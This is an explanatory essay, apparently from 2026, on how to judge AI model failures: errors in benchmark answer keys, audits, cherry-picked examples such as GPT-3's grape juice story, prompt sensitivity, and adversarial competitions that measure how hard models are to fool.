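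Tier 4 now has 43 problems, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 98 percent means it failed about one. Before the corrections, a mathematician who made no mistakes might have scored lower than that because of errors in the test.

### How to settle a dispute

The most convincing check is to have other experts solve the question without seeing the answer key. If two people independently reach the same unusual answer, it is probably right. GPQA relied on this check for its strictest set of 198 questions, which were selected partly by how accurately experts answered them, as *ATLAS* (2026) notes. But the check is slow, because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. It also removes good questions. If the second expert solves 80 percent of the sound questions, requiring both experts to agree will remove nearly all the bad questions but also a fifth of the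 sound ones, which will tend to be the hardest.

A faster method is to have the writer explain the answer and an expert read the explanation. An expert can follow a derivation much faster than produce one, but may also accept its mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam required explanations but still contained errors. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept at first, more explanations were invalid than valid, most often in mathematics and biology because of missing information.

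Blind review guards against the bias that Bowman and Dahl feared in writers who see a model's answer first. Reviewers who get both answers without knowing which is the model's have no reason to favor the expert. They don't always have to solve the question, because finding the flaw in one answer can be enough. But the organizers have to rewrite the answers in a similar style, or the reviewers will recognize the model's. Blinding also doesn't help if the reviewers share the expert's misconception.

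Longer answers take more work to judge. First Proof, a test in which AI models try to prove results supplied by mathematicians, paid expert graders and brought them to Harvard for two days in June 2026. According to Scientific American, this replaced a review process that usually takes half a year or more for a single proof. The magazine quotes one of the organizers calling the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

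In mathematics, a computer can sometimes replace the graders. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, states 68 unsolved problems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. No answer key is needed, because a model succeeds if Lean accepts its proof or disproof. With a budget of $300 per problem for each model, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems and the other four models solved none. Someone still has to check that the Lean version states the intended problem. A model that finds no proof also hasn't given a wrong answer, so its failure can't serve as a counterexample.

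Easy questions avoid most of these problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. If a model's count differs from the answer key, anyone can look at the picture and see which is right. A wrong count is therefore much better evidence against a model than a disputed answer about tendons in a hummingbird's tail, though it is evidence about a different ability.

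None of these methods works well if hardly anyone can judge the answer. The mathematician who found some of the models' answers to his Humanity's Last Exam questions better than his own was a specialist in the subject, and a reviewer from a neighboring field might have accepted his original answers. The 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues couldn't settle include some on which experts still disagreed and some that needed specialists they didn't have. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they couldn't decide roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers that had failed the first check. They had limited their repairs to five fields, so more specialists would have settled some of these. But specialists may never agree on some questions, such as the best reading of a damaged inscription, in which case a model's "failure" is only a difference of opinion.

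### What a useful audit would look like

A published audit of a random sample of a test's questions could settle most of the argument about that test. The reviewers should solve each question before they see the answer key, and shouldn't know what any model answered. Otherwise they will look hardest at the questions that models failed, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, and correct the errors that lower models' scores while leaving the ones that raise them. FutureHouse, Zhai and colleagues, and Epoch AI all used AI to look for faults. This is a good way to repair a test, but it can't give an unbiased error rate unless people also check a random sample of the questions that the AI didn't flag.

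A sample of 200 questions would measure a benchmark's error rate to within about five percentage points if the rate is 18 percent, and to within about two points if it is 2 percent. To find out how many of a model's failures are its own mistakes rather than errors in the benchmark, auditors could draw 100 questions that the model failed and 100 that it passed, and shuffle them. If two reviewers each spent two hours on every question, the audit would take 800 hours. At $100 an hour, it would cost $80,000, less than a sixth of the $500,000 in prizes that Humanity's Last Exam offered question writers. Auditing FrontierMath would cost several times as much.

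The reviewers will also find questions they can't decide, and the audit should report how many. If 5 percent of a model's failures have wrong answer keys and the reviewers can't agree on another 25 percent, then between 70 and 95 percent of the failures are the model's errors.

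## What a single published failure shows

Suppose that everyone agrees about the answer key, so the question was sound and the model got it wrong. In August 2020 GPT-3 received a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." That is plainly wrong about grape juice, but people have used failures like it to support four claims of very different strength:

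| Claim | What it needs besides the failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 sometimes gets everyday matters wrong | Nothing |
| GPT-3 often gets them wrong | A count of every question the critic tried, including those it got right, and a description of how the critic chose them |
| GPT-3 can't reason about everyday matters | Failures that persist when someone changes the wording, instructions and settings to help the model |
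| No language model can | A reason to think that the fault comes from something all language models share and that later ones can't overcome |

### The missing count

People who publish a failure rarely say how many questions they tried first. If an expert tries 300 questions of one kind, the chance of finding at least one failure depends on the model's error rate as follows:

| Error rate on such questions | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
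|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 95% | 3 |
| 5% | nearly 100% | 15 |
| 20% | nearly 100% | 60 |

A reader who learns only that the expert found a failure has some evidence against an error rate of 0.1 percent, but almost none for deciding between 1 percent and 5 percent. The expert is only 1.05 times as likely to find a failure at 5 percent as at 1 percent. If the expert keeps count and reports exactly three failures in 300 tries, that result is about 1,700 times as likely at 1 percent as at 5 percent.

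When thousands of people question a model and the strangest answer spreads online, nobody knows how many others got a sensible answer and didn't think it was worth sharing.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote the grape juice story, published a selection of examples in their MIT Technology Review article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They concluded that GPT-3 had major problems in every area of reasoning they had tested. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) then listed all 157 tests behind the article. They judged 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

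The 157 tests used only about 80 different prompts, most of them run at two settings. One setting always picks the continuation that GPT-3 rates most likely, and the other adds some randomness. The two settings could give opposite results for the same prompt. When the story had bleach mixed into the drink instead of grape juice, the drinker ended up in the hospital in GPT-3's continuation at one setting and said the drink tasted fine at the other.

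Even this tally doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed at everyday reasoning, and Marcus and Davis call their own totals "essentially meaningless". They wrote their questions to be hard. OpenAI hadn't given them access to GPT-3, so they first tried the questions on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of it. They dropped the questions that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of them.

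The dropped questions could make a large difference to GPT-3's success rate. If Marcus and Davis dropped as many questions as they kept, and GPT-3 would have handled 90 percent of the dropped ones well, its success rate on all the questions they wrote would have been about 68 percent instead of 45. If they dropped four times as many as they kept, it would have been about 81 percent.

AI Dungeon was also a poor substitute for GPT-3, because its developers had trained the model further on adventure stories. In *GPT-3*, a long record of experiments with the model, the essayist Gwern Branwen points out that GPT-3 itself solved about half of the questions AI Dungeon had failed.

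Davis later posted another batch of examples, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), and warned that he had chosen them partly because GPT-3 got them wrong. He had left out about ten versions of one story that GPT-3 got right. Such a disclosure takes only a sentence or two and keeps readers from mistaking the list for a representative sample.

### When someone changes the prompt

In The Economist in June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He and his colleague David Bender had asked it absurd questions, and it had answered them as if they were serious. It gave the record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes, and said that the Golden Gate Bridge had last crossed Egypt in October 2016.

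In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) asked GPT-3 two of these questions again. With an ordinary introduction, it still made up answers. When he added a line telling it to reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions, it did so for both, and it still correctly answered where the 1992 Olympics took place. Sejnowski suggests that a person who gave the answers Hofstadter got from GPT-3 might seem to be playing along with a joke.

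The LessWrong user rictic got a similar result in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, this time instructing the model to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Rictic flipped a coin before each question to decide whether it would be real or absurd, made only one attempt, and published it.

Arram Sabeti had already tested that kind of instruction on more questions. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, he reports that GPT-3 correctly sorted 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it misclassified were ones it had no way to answer, such as what Larry Page's email password is.

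But GPT-3 also relied on superficial clues. It labeled a question about how a hard drive works as nonsense, apparently because both of the "how" questions among Sabeti's examples were nonsense. After he added two sensible "how" questions, it answered correctly. One of the nonsense examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 also labeled a sensible question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows as nonsense.

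Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sensible questions from nonsensical ones. He added a third option, "I don't know", and published every question he ran with the new prompt. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. Davis concluded that it did better than chance but wasn't reliable.

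A commenter on rictic's post objected instead that warning the model about nonsense makes the task much easier. People rarely ask absurd questions, so without a warning a model might start with a probability of one in 10,000 that a question is absurd. With a warning, it might start at one in three. To become 80 percent sure that a question is absurd, it needs evidence favoring that conclusion by about 40,000 to 1 without the warning, but only 8 to 1 with it. Crude clues, such as "Egypt" appearing as the object of "transported", might be enough for a model that has been warned, while a person who understands bridges doesn't need the warning.

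The replies therefore refute the claim that GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense at all, but they don't show that it understood the questions as a person would. They also revealed that the question about the walking record wasn't quite nonsense, because in 2015 a Sudanese refugee walked nearly all the way through the Channel Tunnel.

ChatGPT came out later in 2022, and one commenter noted that it apparently got Hofstadter's examples right but still often made things up. Hofstadter later revised his views, as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* recounts.

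### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that researchers should apply the same distinction when they compare people with machines. Before they conclude that a machine lacks an ability, they should check whether something superficial kept it from showing that ability.

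Gwern similarly argues that sampling from GPT-3 can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. He compares this to giving a child an IQ test. A child will find it hard to do well by accident, but can easily do badly if they are frightened, bored or don't speak the language well. He thinks critics should therefore ask whether any prompt works, not just the first one they tried. On one benchmark of word meanings, GPT-3's published score was below chance, and better prompts later raised it above 70 percent.

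The grape juice story may be another case. Gwern warns that including an irrelevant detail in a prompt implies that it matters, because writers usually include details for a reason. A story that mentions a bad cold and a failed attempt to sniff the glass reads like a story about poison. GPT-3 had learned to continue texts, so it could have produced the fatal ending without any false belief about grape juice.

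Gwern's rule has limits, though. If a question has two possible answers and someone tries ten prompts, a model that guesses each time has a 99.9 percent chance of being right at least once. A success shows that the model has an ability only if luck and hints in the prompt are unlikely to explain it. Anyone who searches for a working prompt should therefore count the attempts too, then test that prompt on new questions.

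A critic also needs some way to show that an ability is missing, or defenders could blame every failure on the prompt. Gwern himself used one such method when he gave GPT-3 examples of parity, a task in which the answer is always 0 or 1, and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. They stayed almost exactly equal no matter how many examples he added. This is much better evidence than a wrong answer, because a model that had begun to learn the rule would probably have given the right answer a higher probability.

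For some purposes, performance matters more than capability. Someone who asks GPT-3 a medical question doesn't know which wording gets the best answer, and may not know that wording matters. Hofstadter's questions were therefore better evidence of how GPT-3 answered people who gave it no special instructions than of what it could do.

### Testing old failures on new models

Repeating the question when the next model comes out is another way to find out what a failure meant. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, using nine prompts from Marcus that GPT-2 had failed. In one prompt, two trophies are put on a table and another is added. GPT-2 gave the total as five, and a newer version of GPT-3 gave it as three. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine prompts right, depending on how strictly Alexander graded it.

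He then gave the newer version six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored it 4.5 out of 6. In its completions, the person who drank grape juice no longer died, but a lawyer still went to court in a bathing suit.

Alexander wrote that each failure Marcus listed gets corrected within a year or two. His results don't quite support this, since some of the prompts still failed. He also re-tested only failures, and scores on past failures tend to rise on re-testing even if the model hasn't improved. If an unchanged GPT-3 had a 50% chance of getting each of the six prompts right, it would get at least four right about a third of the time.

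In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) responded by running all 80 of their examples through the newer version. It got 40 right (50 percent), compared with 45 percent of the tests in 2020. Some answers had become worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that seven frogs remain on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five.

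This is a fairer test than Alexander's because it could detect decline as well as improvement. But 80 examples are too few to measure the change well: if we treat the tests as independent, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about 18. Davis and Marcus also graded the answers themselves, knowing which model had written them, and some of the decisions were close. For example, they failed GPT-3 for suggesting that a diner with no spoon might ask for a fork to eat soup, although it had first suggested asking for a spoon. They agree that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers, an improvement that their strict grading mostly did not capture.

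Developers might also have corrected the published examples one at a time. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raises this suspicion about a question on a meaningless correlation. GPT-3 had once answered it with wild theories, but later gave the same sensible answer every time. Alexander tested for this by asking a similar question alongside each of Marcus's, and found no sign of it.

### Does fixing the examples fix the fault?

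In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepts that newer models no longer fail on many of his examples. He thinks this is beside the point, because he and Davis used them to illustrate general weaknesses in physical, social and other kinds of reasoning. Newer models match more patterns because they have seen more text, but in his view they still have no model of how the world works, and anyone who looks for new failures of the same kinds will find them.

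Alexander partly agrees. He imagines an improved version of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, that no longer repeats its greeting when someone says "hello" mid-conversation. Fixing that fault wouldn't make ELIZA intelligent. He says explicitly that his re-tests don't prove Marcus wrong.

But if a failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability, then a success on the same question must be at least some evidence that the model has it, though not necessarily equally strong evidence. Suppose a model with the ability would answer 95 percent of such questions correctly, and one without it would get 50 percent by matching patterns. One failure on a randomly chosen question then favors "lacks it" by 10 to 1, while one success favors "has it" by only 1.9 to 1. Marcus can therefore consistently give failures more weight. But ten independent successes on different questions would together favor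 "has it" by about 600 to 1.

The 10 to 1 ratio also disappears if the critic searched for the failure. In 300 tries, even the model with the ability would almost certainly fail at least once, so finding a failure doesn't show which of the two models the critic tested.

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day. Alexander turned it down in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. GPT-4 later solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, but both men could have predicted that too. Marcus had allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer absurd mistakes per attempt. To test their disagreement, they would have needed a bet on how often GPT-4 would fail on new questions of an agreed kind.

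### From one model to all of them

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, Marcus objects to the claim that he regards the failures as proof that purely statistical AI can't succeed, and complains that Alexander wrongly attributed the word "prove" to him. He did write that large language models are inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world unless developers combine them with other methods. The examples alone can't support "inherently", because each comes from a particular model.

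A critic who wants to reach a conclusion about all language models needs an argument about how they work. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller offered one in 2020, arguing that a model that learns only from text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside the text. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, finds this convincing under some definitions of meaning, but points out that it implies nothing about how well a model will do on tasks that consist entirely of text. Under such definitions, a translation program could have a detailed model of the world and translate perfectly, and still work without meaning.

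Critics without such an argument have to rely on intuition about what these systems could ever learn, and intuition has a poor record here. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker admits that his intuitions about what large networks could do were wrong, though he doesn't think this puts the networks on a path to unlimited ability.

People can also make careless claims about all models by citing a failure after the model that produced it is out of date. Bowman calls this a form of underclaiming, his term for reporting failures in a way that makes the best current systems look less capable than they are. In 2017, Jia and Liang fooled reading-comprehension systems by automatically adding text to the passages. On the harder of their two tests, the best system they studied scored 39, compared with 81 on the original questions. By 2019, a newer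 model scored 69 on the harder test and 89 on the original, so the gap had shrunk from 42 points to 20. Yet in 2020 Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

Bowman also examined ten papers on the behavior of language models from a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa scored 96 percent. A reader of those papers could easily have mistaken BERT's weaknesses for weaknesses of language models in general.

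He thinks underclaiming is often a response to hype and warns that it can backfire. A company that sees a model working well won't trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their warnings about bias too. Governments and researchers also can't prepare for more capable systems if they underestimate current ones.

Ordinary academic habits may explain many of his examples better than resistance to hype does. Researchers who propose a fix have a reason to make the problem look serious. One of the papers he criticizes cites Bender and Koller's argument to justify a new training method, even though that method still trains the model on text alone. The citation was probably not meant to calm hype about language models, since the paper announces a better one. Researchers also copy citations from earlier papers, and they study old models because these are cheap and have published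 results that are easy to check. If these habits are the main cause, underclaiming should be just as common in fields with little hype, and the remedy would be for reviewers to require authors to give the model's name and date with every failure they cite.

### Failures from 2026

Early in 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to get their car washed. Many chatbots recommended walking. According to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge*, skeptics took this as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

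Opper, a company that provides access to many models, then put the question to 53 models. Its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that only 11 chose driving when asked once. The tester, felix089, adds in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* that only five of those 11 were right every time in ten further runs. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, so someone who asked it once could have posted either a success or a failure. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong all ten times. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate with that prompt is unlikely to be above about 26 percent.

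Those failures were therefore not due to chance, but they depended on the test conditions. Another user got the right answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode on. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 still recommended walking, but its answer changed to driving after the user added that the car was at home. The earlier answer may have been based on the car already being at the car wash, or the added sentence may have revealed the trick in the question.

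Opper also had about 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5 percent of them said to drive. The rest surely know that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed. They probably read quickly, saw a short distance and answered a different question. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, suggests a similar explanation for the models' answers, that the short distance pulls them toward "walk" because people usually walk that far.

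The failure lasted for a while. In a later poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, walking got 22 votes and driving got 12. In another Opper poll on the same question, walking got 36 of 49 votes. The polls included smaller models such as GPT-5.4 Mini, so they don't measure how the best models did.

Stronger models also had lapses of this kind. In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI wrote that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed his favorite question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. "Regularly" implies that he tried it more than once, which makes his report better evidence than a single screenshot. But he describes the question as an accidental trick question that people get wrong too. The failures refute any claim that GPT-5.5 Pro never fails at simple arithmetic problems, but they are very weak evidence that the model can't do them.

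Burnham's impression is that such lapses are getting harder to find. Results from SimpleBench, a benchmark that tries to measure them systematically, support this. Over about a year and a half, the best models' scores rose close to the human average. These scores are better evidence than any list of failures because they also reflect the questions that models get right.

Burnham suspects that these mistakes don't matter much in practice, since a model working on a larger task would often notice that something had gone wrong. An agent that arrives at a car wash without a car seems likely to notice, but one that puts a wrong number in a report and never checks it seems less likely to.

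All these results come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Anyone who cites the car wash question as evidence against the newer models without first testing them on it is underclaiming in Bowman's sense.

### A test that both sides could accept

In a better test, critics would write a set of related questions, fix the grading rules, and publish the questions or deposit them with someone neutral before trying any on a model. For the car wash question, the set could include taking a bicycle to a repair shop, a dog to a vet and a suitcase to a luggage shop. It should also include cases in which walking is right, such as going to pay the car wash's bill, because otherwise a model that has merely learned to say "drive" would pass. Varying the distance would test chorrocks's explanation, which predicts fewer mistakes when the car wash is five miles away.

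Testers would run every question several times with a plain prompt, and several times with the best prompt that the model's defenders could write on a fixed budget. The plain prompt measures performance in ordinary use, while the defenders' prompt comes closer to measuring competence. People should answer the same questions, and graders shouldn't know whether an answer came from a person, an old model or a new one.

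The testers would then repeat the whole set on each new model, including the questions that earlier models got right, to detect any decline. They should keep half of the questions private. If a new model improves only on the public half, its developer probably trained it on the published examples.

If a model makes no mistakes on 300 independent questions, its error rate is probably below 1 percent. But 300 versions of the car wash question aren't independent, because a model that answers one correctly will probably answer most of the others correctly too. If the 300 questions instead come from 30 families of ten, and the model gets each family either entirely right or entirely wrong, it could pass all 30 and still fail on nearly 10 percent of the families that critics might have written. A test with many small families is therefore more informative than a test with one large family.

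Old families alone can't settle the argument between Marcus and Alexander, since both expect models to learn them. Critics would also have to write new families for each release, in the same areas of reasoning and with the same number of attempts, and publish all of them, not just the ones a model failed. If models keep learning the old families but fail the new ones as often as before, Marcus is right that developers have been fixing examples and leaving the fault in place. If the failure rate on new families falls with each release, the models are getting better at the kind of reasoning the examples were supposed to test.

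## Does the effort needed to find a failure track ability?

Bowman and Dahl support comparing models by how hard it is to find valid failures in each one, though they object to scoring models on the failures people find. They would hold occasional "adversarial competitions", in which people try to fool several models, and rely on ordinary benchmarks in between.

A competition avoids some of the problems with a test made of questions that a model failed. It also counts the questions a model gets right, and people try to make every model fail, so no model has the advantage of not being the target. The effort needed to find a failure also has no upper limit, whereas a score can't exceed 100 percent. If a model's error rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, its score rises by only one point, but the average number of random questions needed to find a failure doubles from about 50 to about 100.

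### Counting the effort

The simplest measure of effort is the number of attempts per valid failure. It is the inverse of the verified error rate, so a rate of 5 percent means 20 attempts. Another measure, expert hours per valid failure, includes the time people spend thinking before they submit a question. Hours are usually the better measure for experts, because one may submit two carefully planned questions in an hour while another submits thirty quick ones.

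If experts find ten valid failures in 40 hours against one model and ten in 160 hours against another, the second model takes four times as much effort. The 95 percent interval for that ratio is

$$4\times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/10+1/10}}$$

or about 1.7 to 9.6. The second model is probably harder to fool, but the difference could be less than twofold or more than ninefold. With 100 failures against each model, the interval would narrow to between 3.0 and 5.3, but the experts would need 2,000 hours.

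Even these intervals are too narrow if failures come in clusters. An expert who discovers that a model mishandles leap years can produce six failures in an hour, but all six come from one discovery.

The organizers also have to decide how many tries the model gets. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of 100 questions, 41 of which no model solved in the first stage of testing. After three more stages, with repeated tries and other models, only one question remained unsolved. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 19 of the questions, but each in no more than three of its 20 tries. An expert who ran one of those questions once would have had at least an 85 percent chance of seeing a failure.

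### Early trends

Nie and colleagues recorded effort in all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, in which crowd workers wrote statements to fool a model that improved between rounds. The third round added new kinds of passages, so the Wikipedia passages give the fairest comparison:

| Wikipedia passages | Attempts that fooled the model, before checking | Verified error rate | Attempts per valid failure | Average time per valid failure |
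|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 5.5 | 199 seconds |
| Round 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 12.4 | 355 seconds |
| Round 3 | 14.8% | 6.9% | 14.5 | 337 seconds |

Checking apparent failures mattered more as the models improved. Other people confirmed 62 percent of them in the first round and 47 percent in the third. Without this check, the model's error rate would appear to have halved, when it actually fell by almost two-thirds.

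Nie and colleagues say that a lower error rate means a better model if the writers' quality and the passages' difficulty stay constant. But the limit on tries per passage also rose from five to ten after the first round, so writers could spend more tries on passages where they kept failing to fool the model. In an extreme case, writers might fool the model on half their tries for half of the passages and never for the rest. The same model would then have an error rate of 14 percent with a limit of five and 8 percent with a limit of ten.

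The drop between the first two rounds is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The last two rounds had the same limit, and the error rate on Wikipedia passages still fell, from 8.1 to 6.9 percent. Pay went up as the rounds got harder, which probably made people try harder and so pushed the error rate up. However, the time per valid failure fell slightly, so the measures aren't fully consistent.

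*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) compared three models more directly. All three had trained on SQuAD, an ordinary set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers read a Wikipedia passage and earned $2 a session for writing up to five questions about it that the model answered wrongly.

| Target model | Wrong on ordinary questions | Attempts that fooled it | Time per session | People's score on the resulting questions |
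|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 34.5% | 59.4% | 552 seconds | 78.5 |
| BERT | 17.3% | 47.1% | 722 seconds | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 13.1% | 44.0% | 686 seconds | 73.7 |

Ranking the models by how often writers fooled them gives the same order as ranking them by their errors on ordinary questions, which is some evidence that effort tracks ability. But from BiDAF to RoBERTa, errors on ordinary questions fell by 62 percent, while the share of attempts that fooled the model fell by only 26 percent. Kiela and colleagues later cited the study as showing that stronger models take more time to fool, but sessions against RoBERTa were slightly shorter than those against BERT.

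The last column shows how closely another person's answers matched the writers', where 100 is a perfect match. People did worse on the questions that had fooled stronger models, so some of the extra effort may have gone into writing questions that were harder or less clear for everyone.

### The Berkeley weekend

The best-known attempt by experts to stump a model took place in Berkeley, California, on May 17 and 18, 2025. Epoch AI had invited mathematicians to finish Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes it as a showdown between 30 of the world's most renowned mathematicians and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The mathematicians worked in groups of six to write problems they could solve but the model couldn't. Each problem the model failed to solve would earn its writer $7,500.

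On Saturday evening Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, gave o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level open question. It spent two minutes on the related literature, worked through a simpler version and gave a correct solution within about ten minutes. "I was not prepared to be contending with an LLM like this," he told the others. By the end of the weekend, the participants had found ten problems that the model couldn't solve.

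Asok (2025) gives a less dramatic account in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, written with help from five other mathematicians. Epoch AI had advertised the meeting on social media, and the confidentiality agreement covered only the problems. The participants, most of them from California, received a $1,500 stipend and their travel costs. They didn't see the task as writing research problems, because in research nobody knows in advance whether a problem can be solved.

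Some of the people involved also had a stake in the story. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* page lists Ono as one of the five judges, and he worked for Epoch AI as a freelance consultant. Epoch AI disclosed on the symposium's website that OpenAI, which made o4-mini, paid for FrontierMath. Readers of the magazine should know about these ties, though they don't make Ono's description of the model's solution wrong.

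If the 30 mathematicians each worked for 16 hours, they spent about 48 hours per surviving problem. That number is weak evidence about o4-mini's ability. The participants were supposed to arrive with a problem prepared, and according to Asok they spent most of the first day finding out what models could do with such problems. Every problem also needed a definite, hard-to-guess answer that a computer could check. One geometer found it difficult to write anything interesting under those rules.

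The organizers also wanted problems that future models could not solve. Participants worried about any problem that a model seemed close to solving, so they may have left out some that o4-mini got wrong. The model also sometimes got the right answer by solving a much easier related problem, which a teacher would have marked as a fail. The figure of ten is therefore not a count of o4-mini's failures. In addition, no second group tested an older model for comparison.

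Epoch AI reports scores for Tier 4 as a whole, not for the ten problems. The top score that July was 6.3 percent, by o4-mini itself (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the other 20, so that access probably doesn't explain its score.

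In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Some of the ten may have gone unsolved that weekend only because of such errors. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 88 percent on the corrected set. GPT-6 Astra has since missed only about one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of the ten that are still in the set. The ten problems took a roomful of mathematicians a weekend to find and stayed hard for little more than a year.

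### What changes the effort besides the model

People who write questions to fool models get better with practice, which makes later models look weaker than they are. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, describe how a team of linguists and computer scientists prepared for a contest to fool a question-answering model by trying many kinds of question and keeping the ones that worked. One kind asked about a minor figure in a passage that mentioned several people, since the model tended to answer with the most prominent. The team needed five to ten minutes per passage but got faster over time, and they fooled the model with 62 percent of their official questions.

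The contest's writers also skipped passages that looked unpromising. That made sense in a contest, but it left out cases the model would probably have handled well. In a 2021 trial with the same type of question, crowd workers fooled four models between 9 and 21 percent of the time. The contest used a different model, so expertise may not explain the whole gap in success rates, but changing who writes the questions could easily hide the effect of changing the model.

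A prize for each failure encourages people to write obscure or debatable questions, because those are the quickest way to earn it. Sung and colleagues tried to avoid this by holding two competitions, one in which writers submitted questions and a later one in which teams of trivia experts played against models on them. The writing prizes went to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScore, which is higher for questions that skilled people can answer and models can't. The writing competition produced 399 questions, and 182 remained after editing and the experts' complaints.

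Effort can also rise while the model stays the same, because people use up their easy ideas. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence on this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Over 20 rounds, one group of crowd workers wrote examples to fool a fixed model, while a separate group did the same for a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The fixed model's error rate stayed roughly level, while the retrained model's fell. So the number of attempts per failure rose when the model improved, not merely as time passed.

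But more than 100 people took part in each group, and Wallace and colleagues attribute the variation between rounds to differences in workers' success rates. New workers bring new ideas, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the same few experts attacked one model for months. The retrained model had also been trained on the same ten paragraphs the writers were using, which is a much narrower improvement than a new generation of models.

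As models get stronger, there may also be only obscure topics left on which people can beat them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that people will increasingly have to write questions at or beyond the limits of human expertise, where few are qualified. It adds that longer or more complex questions often become ambiguous faster than they become difficult. Writers of the business questions in *EuroExec* (2026) needed about 30 attempts on average to get one past an automatic check by two language models. That is far more than in Adversarial NLI, but the writers could change the grading checklist as well as the question, so some may have succeeded by requiring more in the answer rather than posing a harder problem.

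People who write counterexamples look for patterns in a model's errors, so the effort they need to find a failure is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. Two models might each get 1 percent of ordinary questions wrong, with one model's errors scattered across all topics and the other's all about time zones. Writers would need about 100 attempts to find each failure in the first model, but might need only two in the second once they noticed the pattern. Effort measures how easy a model's errors are to find, which is what matters if people will attack the system.

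### A fair competition

Researchers can control most of these influences by assigning writers to models at random. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) did this with four versions of RoBERTa that differed in their training data. The writers were crowd workers who didn't know which version they faced, and they all earned 20 cents per question plus 50 cents for each confirmed failure. To keep a few prolific writers from dominating the result, the researchers limited each person to 50 questions and calculated an error rate for each writer before averaging. An expert checked every apparent failure.

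| Training data | Score on ordinary questions | Score on questions written to fool an earlier RoBERTa | Verified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 90.4 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| Plus adversarial questions by people | 90.2 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
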